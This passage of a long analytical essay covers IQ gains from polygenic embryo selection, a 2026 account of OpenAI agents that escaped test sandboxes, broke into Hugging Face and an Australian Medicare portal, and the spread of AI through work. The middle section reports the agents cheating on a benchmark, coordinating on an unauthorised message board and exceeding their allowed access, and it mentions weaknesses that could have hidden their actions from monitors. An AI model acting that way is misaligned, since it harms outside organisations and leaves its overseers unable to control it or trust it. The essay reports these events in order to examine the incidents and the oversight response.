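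The adjustment is reasonable, since parents care about ability rather than one test result, but it makes the estimated gain depend on how reliable the test is. If 60% of the variation in siblings' results reflected real differences, the genetic score would explain about 11% of the variation in results. Choosing among five embryos would then gain 4.2 points without the adjustment and 5.4 with it. Both figures are well above the 2019 estimate. But the test is also a stand-in for IQ, and correcting for luck does not account for abilities the test leaves out.

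Two other sources make Nucleus's figure more believable. *Embryo selection*, an analysis on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most 9 points using common variants, and about 3 using the best score of 2016. Nucleus says that its score captures about 62% of the common genetic variation, which would imply a gain of about 7 points. A preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, found an association of about 0.45 between a genetic score and underlying ability within families, close to what Nucleus's 19% implies. Its results were similar in 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine and ten, so they do not seem limited to the UK Biobank.

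### Where the gain shrinks

The seven-point gain is an average for parents who have ten usable embryos and get a baby from the one they choose. Exame notes that many couples get only two or three viable embryos from a cycle. At a standard deviation of 4.65 points, choosing the best of two embryos gains an average of 2.6 points, and choosing the best of three gains 3.9.

The chosen embryo may also fail to implant, or the pregnancy may end in miscarriage. If each embryo has an even chance of leading to a birth and the parents work down the ranking until one does, the baby will often come from the second or third choice. With five embryos, this lowers the expected gain from 5.4 points to about 3.1. Parents could go through more rounds of IVF to get more embryos, but each round costs money and carries medical risks.

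Many families would gain less because of their ancestry. Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry. In the preprint, the correlation between score and ability was only 64% as strong among African American children. If the same were true among siblings, a gain of 5.4 points would fall to 3.5. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* acknowledges that scores generally become less accurate as genetic distance from the original group grows. Yet a Nucleus press release, *Southern California Reproductive Center Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network as Patient Demand Accelerates* (2026), announces a rollout to more than 160 clinics in India and the Middle East.

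Parents who select for one trait may also change others. MeteoWeb mentions research linking selection for educational success to more bipolar disorder. The side effects can also be good. In the preprint, siblings with higher intelligence scores reported better health and had less heart and metabolic disease. Selection seems less likely than editing to cause unexpected harm, because every embryo has an ordinary combination of its parents' DNA. But if thousands of clinics used the same score, a small unnoticed risk would become more common among all their patients' children.

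Nobody can yet compare the forecasts with how selected children turned out, because the first one announced is still in primary school. The people in the UK Biobank grew up in Britain decades ago, and a variant that helped a child in a 1960s classroom might matter less in the 2040s.

### What the doctors and the advertising watchdog decided

In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the leading professional body for American fertility doctors, published *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)*. The opinion calls polygenic embryo testing unproven, even for disease, and says that doctors should use it only in supervised research. It also gives an example of how the results can mislead. For parents of European ancestry, choosing an embryo can cut a child's risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%, but only about 0.34% of Americans have the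 disease, so the actual reduction is 0.12 percentage points.

On intelligence, ASRM says only that choosing traits lies outside reproductive medicine and that nobody should use the test to do it. It does not examine the evidence, so we cannot tell from its opinion whether Nucleus's 5 or 7 points are real. ASRM also cannot stop clinics from offering the test, and neither can any funder, because fertility patients mostly pay for their own treatment.

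About a week before the Vitruvian announcement, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus stop implying in its advertisements that it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. According to MeteoWeb, the division reasoned that an average benefit across large groups does not show that a test can reliably rank four or five real embryos. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. Freedom Bunker had found no ruling on the appeal by early November.

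The division is right that the test does not rank embryos accurately. By Nucleus's own later figures, it picks the most intelligent of five less than half the time. But choosing by a poor ranking can still produce a real average gain across many families, even though it cannot predict the result for any one child. Parents should know both that their odds have probably improved and that the improvement is small compared with everything else that will affect their child.

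The bioethicist Arthur Caplan and James Tabery, who studies the ethics of genetics, go further in Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. They write that the company offers an illusion of control over traits such as IQ, and that the science does not support its claims. Parents who think they are designing a child are under an illusion, but the word is probably too strong for the average effect, which the sibling data support.

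### How fast a population would change

IVF accounted for 2.8% of American births in 2024, according to Exame. If every one of those families had chosen the best of five embryos by Nucleus's score and gained the full 5.4 points, the average for all children born that year would have risen by

0.028 × 5.4 ≈ 0.15 points

In much of the twentieth century, average IQ scores in many rich countries rose by about 3 points a decade without embryo selection. At that rate, scores would rise by 0.15 points in about six months. Children conceived now will reach adulthood in the mid-2040s and would take decades more to replace today's workers.

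Actual use is far lower. Nucleus claims in a press release that more than 3,000 patients are on its waiting list. Even if they all had a baby in the same year, those babies would make up less than one in a thousand American births.

The effect would be easier to see among the highest scorers. In an ordinary population, about 1.3 people in 1,000 have an IQ above 145. In a group whose average is 5.4 points higher, about 4.1 do. If every IVF family selected embryos, about 280 more of the roughly 3.6 million children born in the United States each year would have an IQ above 145, an increase of 6%. The physicist Steve Hsu, who helped found Genomic Prediction, was thinking of these high scorers when he suggested that parents would want a test that tripled their child's chance of getting into MIT, a remark quoted in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko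 and Trejo, 2026).

### More embryos and repeated selection

In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection might eventually raise intelligence. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings, which would require a much better score than today's. The table applies the formula to both cases.

| Embryos to choose from | Expected maximum | Gain with Nucleus's score | Gain on Shulman and Bostrom's assumption |
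|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.7 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.1 | 24.3 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of embryos helps less than the last, because very high scores are rare. Still, choosing from 100 embryos would be a large step up from choosing from five. Clinics cannot offer this today because a woman produces too few eggs in each cycle. Researchers have turned mouse skin cells into eggs that grew into healthy pups, and several groups hope to do the same with human cells. If they succeed, women could avoid the hormone injections and surgery that make IVF unpleasant, so many more people might use it. If a tenth of all parents used a score like Nucleus's to choose the best of 100 embryos, the average for that year's children would rise by about 1.2 points, eight times as much as in the earlier example.

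Repeated selection would be more radical. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. No child would be born until after the last round, so several generations of selection might fit into a few years. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos each round would add less than 65 IQ points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten.

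A gain like that would turn a slow technology into an abrupt increase in power, at least for the families who used it, but the estimate is shaky. Each round reshuffles the DNA and separates some of the variants a score counts from the nearby variants that actually affect intelligence. Mutations could build up in the laboratory cells, and any unwanted effect of selecting for high scores would grow with each round. Most importantly, researchers have tested their scores on ordinary siblings, and nobody knows how a person with a score far above that of anyone alive would turn out. As with embryo editing, the first child would be the first real test, and the results would still take about twenty years.

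### Parental choice and its effects on others

Defenders of selection argue that parents already influence their children's genes. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight points out in Soufi's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that people do so when they choose a partner. Sadeghi makes a similar point in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, citing people who are drawn to someone tall or to an Ivy League graduate. Caring which traits a child will inherit is therefore not new, but the comparison doesn't help parents judge whether the test is worth $40,000.

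A better argument is that selection is hard to describe as harming the child. If the parents had chosen a different embryo, this child would never have existed. An edited child could complain that the editor damaged her DNA, but selection doesn't change a child's DNA. This seems a good reason to treat selection less severely than editing. The argument does not cover the effects on anyone else, or on how the child grows up. ASRM worries that parents might encourage or restrict a child's opportunities based on the score. By Nucleus's own figures, a great many children whose parents paid for a high IQ will be average, and they could easily feel like disappointments.

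Pressure on other parents could build, as Bess feared. The number of university places is limited, so if every applicant gains 5 points, nobody is more likely to get in, but every family has paid. There are early signs of how the practice might spread. Diana Chavkin, a doctor at a Californian clinic that offers Nucleus's test, told CBS News that most patients who hear about it want it. One of them, who spent about $10,000, said she wanted the best chance of a healthy baby, but she also received forecasts of appearance and other traits. Parents can therefore end up choosing for intelligence without deciding that they approve of it.

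Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* describes a survey in which nearly three-quarters of American adults supported testing embryos for certain conditions or traits, but only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease. Nucleus's press release cites support from nearly three-quarters of adults but doesn't mention the lower figure.

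Inequality is a small problem at today's scale but could become a large one over generations. If the gain really comes from DNA, people selected as embryos will pass on about half of it when they have children with unselected partners. Families who selected in every generation and married one another could add roughly 5 points each time, or about 15 over three generations, while families who could not afford selection would gain nothing. The gap would build up over 75 years or more, on top of the advantages that money already buys. Governments would have time to respond, but they might act slowly, as Victorian Parliaments did.

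Public funding would reduce the inequality, and society would benefit little without it. More able people might make more discoveries and create more wealth for everyone to share. Longreads (2026) reports that some investors hope for children who can outsmart superintelligent machines. But an average rise of 0.15 points will do almost nothing for the economy. To have a large effect, a government would have to encourage millions of parents to use IVF and select embryos, which would increase the pressure on those who refused. It would also be officially preferring some people's genes to others', as American states did in the twentieth century when they sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025) objects that embryo screening stigmatises disability and undermines unconditional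 love, and those fears would be more serious if the state promoted screening.

The large benefits and dangers are both well in the future, and for now parents mostly risk wasting money on a forecast they misunderstand. Regulators could reduce that risk fairly cheaply by requiring companies to state the expected gain over an average embryo, for the number of embryos a couple actually has and for people of their ancestry. They could also require companies to follow the children, with their families' consent. Selection is slow enough that a society could learn from the first generation before most people used it, but it would need records of how those children turned out.

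## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and the response

A country could watch embryo selection for twenty years before it changed the population much. Governments have had far less time to respond to AI agents, which are language models that can operate a computer on their own. In June and July 2026, agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody had told them to. The damage was small. Companies and officials have since published dates for most of what happened, so we can measure how quickly they noticed the break-ins, told the victims and acted.

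### Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using agents with fewer safeguards than its public products. It meant to keep the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they reached the internet anyway and looked for answers to the test. By 11 July they were inside the live systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

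The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board that week, although each should have been working alone.

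The agents attacked Hugging Face to raise their scores on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they got it. They therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. The attack continued even after one agent reasoned that it was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI later found that it had rewarded similar cheating during training.

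OpenAI had missed several warnings. An agent first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May, and around that time an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the internal service that held the board. The security team removed some exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had made a new board.

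OpenAI says the people who led the July repair did not understand what the board was for. So part of the company had known about the problem for over a month, while the people who could have stopped the tests were treating it as an ordinary security fault. They fixed that fault but not its cause, so the early warning was wasted.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. It told the police and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own decisive alert came only on 19 July, after its agents had attacked the company's internal systems. OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

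### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, and nobody had noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then got into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and read parts of the portal's internal files and settings. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

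Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* mentions some doubt about whether this was a hack or just someone reading published information. But OpenAI's own email to the government describes access to internal program files and a security weakness that needed fixing, which makes the more innocent explanation hard to believe.

OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review billions of its agents' past runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, nine days after the email was sent, and he announced the breach on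 23 September.

The announcement came 96 days after the break-in. Nobody knew about the break-in for about 54 of those days. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia, and the government knew for the last 13 days before the announcement.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and conceded that it should have spoken up much sooner. Services Australia needed very few facts to start looking for the weakness, and until it fixed the portal, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

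The table counts the days from each break-in.

| Step | Hugging Face | Days | Medicare portal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 0 | 19 June | 0 |
| Victim knew | By 13 July | 2 | 11 September | 84 |
| OpenAI knew its agents had done it | 20 July | 9 | By 12 August | 54 |
| Public knew of OpenAI's part | 21 July | 10 | 23 September | 96 |
| Company acted | 19 July, began stopping the tests | 8 | 6 October, described new rules on telling victims | 109 |
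| Government acted | Late August, Alabama demanded documents | about 45 | 10 November, Australia announced plans for a law | 144 |

Hugging Face did much better than Services Australia partly because its attackers generated so much activity. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A single agent accessed Services Australia's Medicare portal for about an hour before dawn. This less active break-in went unnoticed for longer, which is worrying because a more capable agent could presumably get what it wanted in fewer steps.

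### How many more

Days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had compromised three organisations during badly configured tests. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems before release. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to keep a systematic log of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

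OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Its review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). In the autumn, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, using about 7,000 specialised chips to process some 50 petabytes of data. Few potential victims could afford a similar review, and they do not have the agents' records, so often only the company that ran an agent can find out what it did.

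### The pauses

OpenAI has paused training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had stopped some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. After it restarted, another research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. This second pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October.

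The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It cited safety concerns, days after the Australian breach became public, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks in the summer and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

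During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. OpenAI fixed the problems the agents had found and reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

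On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

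These pauses slowed OpenAI in its race with competitors. But the second lasted only 11 days, while the recombinant DNA researchers paused for about seven months and then had to follow their funder's rules. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what to fix and when the repairs were good enough.

### What governments did

Australia has gone furthest in response to the Medicare breach. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. It plans to create a regulator that could fine AI companies that fail to report incidents "rapidly" or refuse independent checks of their models. The review also suggested a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

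None of this is law yet. The review recommends that officials consider a reporting rule but does not create one or set a start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government expects to put its AI standards before parliament in 2027. The professional body for Australian technology workers has asked where the government will find people with the skills to test the models, a fair question for any country planning such tests.

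The police have not opened a criminal investigation, and said they had received no formal report of a crime. *Thinkable Review* argues for relying mainly on ordinary law to prevent such break-ins. If executives risked ruin when their agents hacked someone, they would have to find a way to prevent it, and politicians would not need to understand the engineering. This approach is appealing because it holds the people who know most about the agents responsible for them.

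But a company can be punished only if someone discovers the break-in. In the Medicare portal case, the only witness was the company that would have faced the charges, and it found the break-in by choosing to search its own records. A company that expects to be prosecuted for whatever it finds has good reason to search less thoroughly. Liability could work well alongside a duty to keep records and report quickly, with a heavier penalty for failing to report than for the accident itself. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

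Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. By the end of September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating several leading AI companies. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors.

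Some binding rules existed before the break-ins, but they fit these incidents badly, and none would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. California's law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but most of its definition covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a breach like the one at Medicare would probably not count. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. The European Union requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026, after both break-ins.

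Criminals are also using AI to attack governments. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI had enabled a cyberattack in November that locked people out of their online benefits accounts. He also said officials had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to *Early Edition* (2026), a digest from the Australian policy institute ASPI. People were behind these attacks, unlike the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, but the same overworked security teams have to deal with both.

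### A warning that worked, or luck

The record can support a fairly hopeful view. Hugging Face stopped a new kind of attack within two days, and no victim seems to have suffered lasting harm. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and published a 37-page technical report. It also let critics into its offices, and they published 91 pages of their own. OpenAI did not respond properly to the May escapes until 19 July, but in September it stopped its most advanced training within days. A law in 2027 would be very quick compared with Britain's factory acts.

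The incidents also support researchers who expect clumsier AI systems to give themselves away before dangerous ones appear. OpenAI's agents crashed a service, left messages for one another and wrote out their reasoning in words that investigators could read.

On the pessimistic view, the damage was small mainly because the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, not because OpenAI's controls limited it. The agents had administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including passwords for its security monitoring. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more harm before anyone cut them off.

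How people found the break-ins is also discouraging. Hugging Face announced the July attack on its systems before OpenAI knew about it. The review that followed led to the discovery at Medicare, so if the July attack had been quieter, both might have stayed hidden. Nobody outside the companies can say what share of all break-ins has been noticed, and the companies may not know either.

The independent investigation was valuable but narrow. Three reviewers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and they say the company did not secretly remove anything important to their conclusions (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). But OpenAI had asked them to look at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The warnings in May fell outside that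 period, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why it missed them.

The hopeful view seems right that people can cope. The victims recovered, and their losses were small enough that everyone could try again. The view is less convincing about adaptation, because nearly every improvement so far depends on a company choosing to keep it while competitors release more capable models. The company with the best-documented mistakes has since been unusually open about them, but a less open one could have kept quiet about a breach like Medicare's at little risk.

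Amodei's imagined country of geniuses would appear around 2027, the year Australia's parliament is due to receive its bill. If he is roughly right, even a law passed quickly could come after the systems it is meant to control.

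## How fast AI is spreading through work and research

Whether Australia's planned law comes in time depends on how quickly AI changes the country. Researchers disagree about this partly because they study different evidence. Some look at how fast AI improves in the laboratory and expect a century of technological progress within ten years. Others look at how slowly offices, hospitals and governments adopt new tools and expect the change to take decades. By late 2026 AI models had improved very fast, but most firms still reported little effect on their jobs or output.

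### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a detailed argument for speed. They start with the amount of thinking that goes into research. The human part grows by about 4% a year. The AI part grows much faster, because companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models each year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. If both trends continue, the number of AI researchers that companies could run grows by

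2.5 × 10 = 25 times a year

That is an increase of 2,400% a year, or 600 times the human rate.

Such growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a tiny share of it, but this can change very quickly. Suppose AI supplies 1% as much research effort as people do. After a year of 25-fold growth, it supplies about a quarter as much, and the total has risen by less than 30%. After a second such year, it supplies nearly six times as much as people do, and the total is about seven times its starting level. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match all human research effort within two decades, and possibly within one.

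Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easy discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to fit a century of progress at the recent pace into that decade. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, where companies can no longer enlarge their training runs, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold over a decade.

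This argument does not require AI to set off a self-sustaining acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds to a "software feedback loop", in which AI systems develop better AI, which then does better research. The loop keeps going only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. If one generation of AI doubled the performance of the next, but that second generation improved its successor only 1.5-fold, progress would soon slow.

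The argument seems to me weakest on physical research, since nobody can run a ten-year drug trial in one year. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computing and simulation could advance quickly while medicine lagged. But a century of progress in mathematics with ten years of progress in medicine would change daily life much less than the twentieth century did, with its antibiotics, tractors and power grids. Uneven progress could still produce some dangerous things quickly, such as software for breaking into computers.

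To show what the full acceleration would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In this version, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

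Human deliberation, elections and court cases do not speed up with technology. If people also thought and negotiated ten times as fast, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The American and Soviet governments did not set up a hotline in the 17 years between the Trinity test and the Cuban crisis. At ten times the speed, they would have had about 20 months. AI advisers might help leaders understand a crisis faster, but the leaders would still have to trust the advice and reach agreement with their rivals.

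### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its large effects to take decades. They argue that a new method changes society only after people have built products with it, learned to use them and reorganised their institutions. The examples in the table come mostly from slides that Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference.

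| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Limited computing power, researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Making the model reliable enough for real work |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Habits, training, learning what can go wrong |
| Institutional change | New job roles, rules and laws | Getting many people to agree and change together |

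A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows how hard the product stage can be. The software company Epic found that the tool worked well in its own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection. Safety concerns also slow learning from experience. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades to improve because their developers could not let them crash freely.

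Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of American factories. Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). The table shows how long the rest of the transition took. The shares of factory power come from David (1990) for 1899, from horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* for 1909, and from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) for the later years. The index of output per hour worked, which starts at 100 in 1879, comes from Devine.

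| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive power | Output per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | About 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 322 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the ten years to 1919, and then by 72% in the next ten. The gains from electric motors were delayed partly by the design of factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long metal shafts under the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. Later they drove small groups of machines from shorter shafts, and eventually they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a lighter, single-story building. But this often required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still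 worked.

Economic conditions also favoured electrification in the 1920s. David and Wright point out that power had become cheaper and that the end of mass immigration from Europe had made workers much more expensive, which gave owners a reason to reorganise. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds that electrification raised average wages but also raised the rewards for skill and cut labour's share of income, similar to what Allen argues happened in early industrial Britain.

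The comparison has limits. AI runs on computers that most offices already own, so employers do not have to wait for an old building to wear out, though they still have to reorganise the work. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that a gradual start would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. This seems right, because an electric motor could not help design a better motor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. They doubt that even self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because better software cannot remove obstacles outside the software.

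### What models can do and how much people use them

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the longest tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three and a half hours, though it later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. MacAskill and Moorhouse had cited an estimate that this task length doubles about every seven months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

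METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so nobody knows how much further the best models have gone. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and the measure only requires a model to succeed half the time, which is too unreliable for most jobs.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly. About 18% of American firms used it in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Both figures come from the same Census Bureau question. If use kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of firms would be using AI by early 2031, though adoption rarely follows a straight line. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* found signs of a stall in late 2025, when its own employment-weighted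 estimate, based on a narrower Census question, had slipped to 11%.

Measured AI adoption depends heavily on who is asked and what counts as use. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports on a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of them said their firms used some form of AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Goldman Sachs surveyed small-business owners who had completed its training programme and are probably keener than most. In August 2026, 86% of them used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18% of the AI users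 had tried agents or similar tools that act on their own.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because people who have access to a tool may not use it for much. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

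Working hours are a fairer basis than numbers of users for comparing AI with electricity, because the factory figures count the power that motors could supply. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That put AI roughly where electric motors were in 1899 or a little before. AI reached that point within two years of ChatGPT's release, while electric motors had taken about 16 years. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption lags far behind invention, but the lag could be much shorter for AI than it was for electricity.

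### Jobs, especially for the young

Most employers have not cut jobs because of AI. In the survey of executives, more than 90% reported no effect on employment between 2023 and 2025, and 89% reported none on productivity. Klement (2026), in *High hopes*, notes that the executives expect AI to have more effect over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7% on average. Among the small-business owners who used AI, 84% had made no change to their workforce, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some.

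Young workers may be an exception. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, but its data ended in 2024, when the models were much weaker.

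These findings are compatible if employers are mostly hiring fewer people rather than laying people off. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. People looking for a first job would suffer most, and studies of existing staff would largely miss them. Still, AI may not explain the whole gap. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose, which also hurt young programmers.

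A single trade can change within a few years even when the national average changes slowly, as happened to the handloom weavers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that copywriters and translators have already lost many jobs.

### AI research done by AI

The companies that build AI have adopted it far faster than their customers have. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic produced these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

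OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

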